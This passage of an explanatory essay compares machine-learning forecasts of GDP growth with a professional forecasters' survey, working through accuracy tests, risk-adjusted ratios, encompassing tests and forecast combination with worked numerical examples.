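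The network does not appear to have had a steady advantage over the survey in individual quarters. For the third quarter of 2008, the network's forecast missed by 2.6 percentage points and the survey's by 0.1. From 2009 to 2018, the network was closer about half the time. Loermann and Maas count the first quarter of 2009 as a large miss by the survey, which forecast −5.2 percent against an outcome they give as −3.3 percent. Nyman and Ormerod list the third estimate of GDP growth for that quarter as −5.49 percent, which would make the survey's miss 0.3 points instead of 1.9.

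### A year ahead and more

The survey is easier to match at longer horizons, partly because all forecasts become less accurate and drift toward average growth. Fen and Undavia find that the survey's RMSE rises from 1.86 one quarter ahead to 2.65 five quarters ahead. The pooled recurrent network and the automated choice beat the survey only at five quarters ahead, with RMSEs of 2.60 and 2.61.

Those wins are about 2 percent. With 46 quarters, a Diebold-Mariano test could not detect a gap that small even if the models' and the survey's errors had a correlation of 0.95. Machine learning may also explain little of the gain, because an ordinary linear model did almost as well. A vector autoregression, which forecasts GDP from four past values each of GDP, consumption and unemployment, had an RMSE of 2.63 when trained on data pooled across countries and 3.08 when trained on American data alone.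 Pooling countries accounts for most of these models' gain over the survey at this horizon.

Nyman and Ormerod report a much larger gap. In forecasts for three quarters after the survey, the panel's mean had an adjusted R² of 0.009 over 1990–2016, while the random forest had 0.149. An ordinary regression on the same variables as the forest also reached only 0.009, so the forest's flexibility seems to have mattered here.

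R² exaggerates the difference for anyone used to thinking in RMSE. The errors left over after each regression have a typical size proportional to the square root of 1 − R²:

√[(1 − 0.149) ÷ (1 − 0.009)] = 0.93

The forest's remaining errors over the 105 quarters were therefore about 7 percent smaller than the survey's. That is a respectable lead, but the regression had adjusted the forecasts in hindsight. An extra point of growth in the forest's forecast went with only 0.67 points of extra actual growth, so its raw forecasts varied too much. Nyman and Ormerod don't report the RMSE of the raw forecasts or test the difference from the survey.

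Their main interest is recessions. The panel's mean forecast for three quarters ahead was never negative between 1970 and 2016. The forest's forecasts were, even six quarters ahead, a horizon the quarterly survey doesn't cover:

| Quarter | Growth, third estimate | Forest's forecast six quarters earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 Q1 | 0.96 | 2.40 |
| 2008 Q2 | 2.83 | 2.69 |
| 2008 Q3 | −0.51 | 2.11 |
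| 2008 Q4 | −6.34 | 2.07 |
| 2009 Q1 | −5.49 | −2.63 |
| 2009 Q2 | −0.74 | −3.60 |
| 2009 Q3 | 2.24 | −1.93 |
| 2009 Q4 | 5.55 | 0.33 |

The forest predicted a deep recession a year and a half in advance, which is impressive, and it gave no false alarms in the other years. But it placed the recession too late, which increased its errors. Its RMSE over these eight quarters is 4.19, about 10 percent lower than the 4.66 from a constant forecast of 2.5 percent growth. The two MAEs are almost the same, at 3.47 and 3.53. The whole RMSE gain comes from the first quarter of 2009, and without that quarter the constant forecast has the smaller errors.

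Nyman and Ormerod took some care to avoid hindsight. They used the random forest's default settings, chose variables on theoretical grounds without checking how they correlated with growth, and relied mainly on interest rates and share prices, which are not revised after publication. The fourth variable, the ratio of private debt to GDP, is a reasonable choice for anyone who thinks deep recessions have monetary causes. But it must have seemed a more obvious choice in 2016, after the financial crisis, than in 2007.

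The 2026 results for four quarters ahead are inconclusive. The random forest's RMSE was 8 percent above the survey's in 2007–2019, which includes the same recession, and 14 percent below it in 2022–2025. TabPFN was the best model at that horizon in the earlier period and beat the survey by 1 percent. The results in Goulet Coulombe's companion paper, which also account for how badly a forecaster can fail, are more favorable to the survey at the longer horizons before the pandemic.

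### Correcting the panel

In *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma use a machine-learning algorithm and a large set of economic data to estimate the systematic errors in survey forecasts, which they call belief distortions. They find that even professionals give too much weight to their own judgment and too little to public information. Forecasts of GDP growth and inflation swing widely between optimism and pessimism, and the distortions change with the shocks that drive the business cycle.

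Bianchi and colleagues conclude that algorithms could correct errors in human judgment and improve accuracy. This is easier than beating the panel with an independent forecast, because a correction starts from a forecast that thirty-odd professionals have already produced. Such an improvement is evidence that the panel leaves some information unused, but not that a model could forecast as well without the panel.

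The correction also has to work in real time, and Liu and Vasnev's simple correction did not for GDP. A bias that changes direction with the business cycle is harder to correct than a constant one because the algorithm has to detect the change as it happens.

### Pretrained models

The eight models in the 2026 study include TabPFN, the network pretrained on artificial tables. It takes the table of past quarters and the current values of the predictors as input and produces a forecast in a single pass. In 2007–2019 it was as accurate as the survey one quarter ahead, 6 percent less accurate at two quarters and 1 percent more accurate at four. In 2022–2025 it was 15, 19 and 30 percent more accurate at the same horizons.

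| TabPFN relative to the survey | 1 quarter ahead | 2 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, 2007–2019 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| MAE, 2007–2019 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| RMSE, 2022–2025 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MAE, 2022–2025 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

TabPFN is the only model in the study that trailed the survey by so little in the first period and beat it on both RMSE and MAE at every horizon in the second. It did this without being adapted to macroeconomics, which is some evidence that general pretraining on small tables can partly make up for having only 250 quarters of data. In 2022–2025, though, it was slightly less accurate than the autoregression at one and two quarters ahead, with RMSE ratios of 1.02 and 1.06.

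Large language models are harder to compare with the survey because their forecasts can suffer from look-ahead bias. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar applied these models to macroeconomic forecasting in 2024. Goulet Coulombe cites work by Alam and colleagues (2025) at the San Francisco Fed as evidence that the bias affects language models' inflation forecasts in practice, and therefore considers it an advantage that TabPFN was trained on artificial tables.

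## What can two similar average errors hide?

The neural network and the survey had almost the same RMSE for GDP growth one quarter ahead in 2007–2019. One may still have had errors of about the same size each quarter, while the other was very accurate in a few quarters and far off in some others. Each forecast may also have contained information that the other lacked, in which case combining them could be more accurate than using either alone.

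### Forecast gains as returns

Two investment funds can have the same average return and very different risks, so investors look at how the return varies as well. Goulet Coulombe applies this idea to forecasts in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*. A forecaster's return in one quarter is the gain over the autoregression:

return = autoregression's squared error − forecaster's squared error

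The survey has returns too, because the benchmark here is the autoregression. The paper adapts four measures from finance:

- The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns.
- The Sortino ratio divides the average return by a measure of losses only: square the negative returns, count the positive ones as zero, average over all quarters and take the square root.
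- The Omega ratio is the sum of the positive returns divided by the total size of the negative ones.
- Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in the running total of returns from an earlier peak.

Here are three invented forecasters over six quarters:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 1, 2, 0, 1, −1, 3 | 6, 5, −4, −3, 4, −2 | 11, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Average return | 1 | 1 | 1 |
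| Sharpe ratio | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Sortino ratio | 2.45 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Omega ratio | 7.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Maximum drawdown | 1 | 7 | 5 |

All three have the same RMSE because they improved on the same autoregression by the same average amount. B and C have similar Sharpe ratios because the standard deviation treats C's gain of 11 as risk. The Sortino ratio ignores the size of that gain when measuring risk, so C's is well above B's. Only the drawdown depends on the order of the quarters. B's running total goes 6, 11, 7, 4, 8, 6, so its largest fall is 7, from 11 to 4. If B's gains and losses had alternated, the drawdown would have been 4 and the other figures would be unchanged.

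### The Sharpe ratio and the Diebold-Mariano statistic

Without autocorrelation, the long-run variance of the returns equals their ordinary variance, and the DM statistic against the autoregression becomes:

DM = average return ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √n) = √n × Sharpe ratio

Forecaster A's Sharpe ratio of 0.71 gives a DM statistic of 1.73 over six quarters. Over 24 similar quarters, the DM statistic would double, while the Sharpe ratio would stay at about 0.71. Both reflect how steady the gains are, but the DM statistic also depends on the number of quarters.

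The survey's Sharpe ratio four quarters ahead in 2007–2019 was 0.64, which implies a DM statistic of √51 × 0.64, or 4.6, before adjusting for autocorrelation. The published statistic is 2.57. Autocorrelation accounts for the difference. The paper lists a value of 0.53 at lag 1, and if it fades by the same factor at each further lag, the statistic falls to about 2.5. The figures fit less well one quarter ahead. The Sharpe ratio of 0.47 implies a statistic of 3.4, which the listed autocorrelation of 0.25 would lower to 2.6, but the published value is 1.56. Correlation at longer lags could explain the rest, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

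Gains that come in streaks raise the DM statistic less than scattered gains do, so Goulet Coulombe regards the statistic itself as a kind of risk-adjusted measure. But the same adjustment makes a long losing streak look less severe.

### The GDP results

These are the ratios for GDP growth in 2007–2019, based on squared errors:

| | Sharpe, 1 quarter ahead | Omega, 1 ahead | Sortino, 1 ahead | Sortino, 2 ahead | Sortino, 4 ahead |
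|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.44 | 4.03 | 2.85 | −0.30 | 1.58 |
| Survey | 0.47 | 3.78 | 1.80 | 1.46 | 1.97 |
| TabPFN | 0.35 | 2.40 | 1.18 | 0.16 | 1.28 |
| LGB+ | 0.29 | 2.13 | 1.11 | −0.33 | −0.54 |
| Neural network | 0.30 | 2.22 | 1.09 | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| Ridge regression | 0.39 | 2.61 | 1.01 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.24 | 1.69 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

The neural network's average gain one quarter ahead was slightly larger than the survey's, but its Sortino ratio was much lower, at 1.09 against 1.80. The ratio was lower because the network's typical shortfall against the autoregression, calculated by dividing the average gain by the Sortino ratio, was nearly twice the survey's.

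The survey had the highest Sortino ratio at both longer horizons. Two quarters ahead, the random forest had the same average gain as the survey but only about half its ratio. Four quarters ahead, TabPFN had a slightly larger average gain than the survey, but its ratio was about a third lower.

### Does the survey rarely fail badly?

Goulet Coulombe concludes that the survey is hard to beat because "it rarely fails badly", not because it is the most accurate. I think the 2007–2019 GDP figures partly support this, and the rest of the evidence supports it less.

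Kernel ridge regression is the clearest exception. One quarter ahead, it had a larger average gain than the survey, higher Sortino and Omega ratios, and a slightly smaller drawdown. But it would have been hard to pick in advance, because it did worse than the autoregression two quarters ahead and was the least accurate of the ten forecasters in the tables for unemployment one quarter ahead. The survey wasn't reliable for every variable either, since it had the second-largest drawdown in those unemployment forecasts.

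The results also depend on the loss function. With absolute errors, the Sortino ratios for GDP one quarter ahead are 1.25 for ridge regression, 0.88 for kernel ridge and 0.76 for the survey. The survey still leads at the longer horizons.

None of these ratios has a standard error, and Goulet Coulombe presents them as descriptions, not tests. The Sortino ratio is especially fragile when losses are rare, because a few quarters determine its denominator. Suppose the autoregression's RMSE is 2.5 points, and the sample of 51 quarters gains a 52nd in which the autoregression misses by 1 point and the survey by 2.7. The survey's Sortino ratio for forecasts one quarter ahead would drop from 1.80 to about 0.96. That would be below the neural network's 1.09 if the network had no such quarter.

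"Fails badly" also has a narrow meaning here: doing much worse than the autoregression. If the autoregression misses a recession quarter by 8 points and the survey misses it by 7, the survey's return is 64 − 49 = 15, which counts as a large gain, though a finance ministry that relied on the survey would hardly consider a 7-point miss a success. The survey itself is the natural benchmark for deciding whether to replace it with a model, but the paper doesn't report ratios against the survey.

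The survey did fail badly after the pandemic, even in this narrow sense. In the 13 quarters of 2022–2025, its one-quarter-ahead forecasts had a Sortino ratio of −0.79, and only two of the other nine forecasters had a lower average return or a larger drawdown. Its four-quarter-ahead forecasts had a good ratio, 2.25, but seven of the nine had higher ratios.

The abstract suggests that the survey's reliability may reflect the value of judgment. Pooling could also explain it, since the survey's median reduces the effect of many individual mistakes, while the exercise includes no average across models. Such an average might well have had fewer quarters with large errors than any single model.

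### Does the model deserve any weight?

A forecast encompassing test compares information instead of accuracy. Imagine mixing the two forecasts, with weight w on the model:

mixture = (1 − w) × survey's forecast + w × model's forecast

Subtracting the survey's forecast from the outcome turns this into a regression:

survey's error = w × (model's forecast − survey's forecast) + remainder

If w is zero, the gap between the forecasts does not help predict the survey's errors, and the survey encompasses the model. If w is positive, moving the survey's forecast part of the way toward the model's would have made it more accurate. In August 2026, the survey's forecast of 2.5 percent proved too low, so moving it toward a model forecast of 3.5 percent would have shifted it in the right direction, and moving it toward 1.5 percent in the wrong direction.

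Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, found that the ordinary regression test of w is unreliable when errors aren't normally distributed. Their alternative reuses the Diebold-Mariano machinery with a different series:

dₜ = survey's error × (survey's error − model's error)

The bracket equals the model's forecast minus the survey's, so d is positive whenever the model's forecast and the actual outcome fall on the same side of the survey's forecast. The researcher divides the average of d by its standard error, as before, and uses a one-sided test because a negative weight rarely makes sense. In 2017 Harvey and colleagues found that negative variance estimates are about as common in this test as in the test of equal accuracy, and their advice on the fixed-m method applies here too.

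Swapping the two forecasters tests whether the survey should get any weight when combined with the model. Both tests can reject the null hypothesis, in which case each forecast contains useful information that the other lacks.

Yang and colleagues ran an encompassing test on Chinese growth for 2014–2023. The estimated weights on the machine-learning forecasts were all around zero, so the models added little or no information to the chief economists' forecast. They suggest that the economists had more up-to-date information, and that models need data on public health, freight, traffic and news in volatile periods. The pandemic probably dominates this result, because least squares gives the most influence to the largest errors, and the models' largest errors were in 2020–2022. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models deserved some weight in the calm years before.

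### Why a less accurate forecast can help

If both forecasts are unbiased, the best weight on the model is positive whenever:

correlation between the two errors < survey's RMSE ÷ model's RMSE

A model whose RMSE is 10 percent higher than the survey's should therefore get some weight in a combined forecast if the correlation between their errors is below 0.91. Kernel ridge regression's RMSE was 12 percent higher than the survey's two quarters ahead, and the threshold is still 0.89. The model is less accurate on average, but in some quarters it errs in the opposite direction from the survey, so combining the forecasts partly cancels their errors.

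The size of the benefit depends on the correlation. Suppose the survey's RMSE is 2.0 and the model's is 2.2:

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the model | RMSE with that weight | RMSE of a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 1.87 | 1.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.07 |

For GDP forecasts the lower rows are probably more realistic, and there the model adds almost nothing.

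The best weight is also hard to estimate. At a correlation of 0.8, a regression on 40 independent quarters would give it a standard error of about 0.23, nearly as large as the weight. An encompassing test would usually fail to detect that the weight differs from zero. The exact best weight would cut the mean squared error by 0.13, but estimation error adds back about 0.10. The resulting mean squared error is 3.97, the same as for a simple average, which needs no estimation.

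### Who was uniquely right?

Goulet Coulombe proposes another measure of unique information, the Edge Ratio. For each quarter, take the lowest loss among all the other forecasters. If the forecaster in question did better than that, the difference is a win, and otherwise it is a regret. With M forecasters:

Edge Ratio = (sum of wins ÷ sum of regrets) × (M − 1)

Suppose three forecasters make predictions for two quarters. Forecaster A has squared errors of 1 and 9, B has 2 and 2, and C has 9 and 1. B is by far the most accurate overall but is never the best in either quarter, so B's Edge Ratio is zero. A and C each beat the next-best forecaster by 1 in one quarter and trail the best by 8 in the other, which gives each a ratio of (1 ÷ 8) × 2 = 0.25.

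For GDP in 2007–2019, the survey's Edge Ratio was 0.08 at one and two quarters ahead and 1.10 at four. Goulet Coulombe interprets this to mean that the survey is consistent at short horizons and offers unique information at the longest, where judgment may help most. Kernel ridge regression's ratio never exceeded 0.02, so some other model nearly always matched or beat its steady gains one quarter ahead.

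The paper gives about 1 as the expected ratio when no forecaster has a unique advantage. That assumes wins are as large as regrets, which is unlikely, because the best of ten forecasters usually beats the runner-up by a little, while the typical forecaster trails the best by a lot. For ten equally good forecasters with independent, exponentially distributed losses, the ratio is 1/9, or about 0.11. Compared with that value, 0.08 is unremarkable and 1.10 is high.

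The neural network's ratio was even higher four quarters ahead, at 1.18. With absolute errors, it fell to 0.28 while the survey's rose to 1.23, so the survey's result is more robust.

A model can have a high Edge Ratio without forecasting well. One quarter ahead, plain boosted trees had the highest ratio (0.93), followed by a factor-augmented autoregression (0.85), which adds a few common factors to the usual lags. Neither beat the plain autoregression on RMSE. A model with volatile forecasts will sometimes be the closest by luck, and nobody knows beforehand in which quarters.

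The ratio also depends on which other forecasts are included. Adding an exact copy of the neural network would reduce the network's ratio to zero, because the copy would always match it, and would raise the survey's ratio by about a tenth through the M − 1 factor. The models in this exercise share their data, and some are closely related, such as the two versions of LGB+. None of them is similarly related to the survey, which helps the survey's ratio.

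### Combining forecasts in practice

Bates and Granger gave the standard example of combining forecasts in 1969, and Liu and Vasnev reproduce it. Two methods forecast monthly airline passenger miles for 1953, with mean squared errors of 196 and 188. Their simple average had a mean squared error of 150, 20 percent below that of the better method. In July one method missed by −24 and the other by +10, so the average missed by −7. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.56 between the two sets of errors, much lower than one would expect between two good GDP forecasts.

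Bates and Granger also showed how to calculate the best weights from past errors, but in practice simple averages are often more accurate than averages using those weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Liu and Vasnev found it in the survey's unemployment forecasts, using six panelists who answered most rounds between 2000 and 2019. The simple mean was more accurate than five of the six. Combining the forecasts with weights estimated from the panelists' past forecasts gave a mean squared error 3 percent higher than the simple mean's.

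A less drastic way of weighting the panelists has done better. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, give less weight to a panelist whose current forecast is far from the rest, but pull the weights toward those based on past accuracy. A panelist with a good record can therefore disagree with the others and still influence the combined forecast. Each quarter, they set the balance between the two considerations using the previous 16 quarters.

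For growth in nominal GDP, which includes inflation, this lowered the error by 4 percent relative to the panel's simple mean over 2000–2025. The gain was about 6 percent for the current quarter and 3.5 percent for the next. The one-sided p-value for the average over both horizons was 0.078. Weights based only on past accuracy did slightly worse than the simple mean. Weights from a regression of outcomes on the panelists' past forecasts gave an error 72 percent higher, as one might expect from fitting a weight for each of many panelists to so short a history.

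Su and colleagues combined the panelists' forecasts with each other, so their gain comes from making better use of the panel's information. A machine-learning forecast could be added to the same scheme as if it came from another panelist. It would get little weight when it was far from the other forecasts, unless its past forecasts had been accurate.
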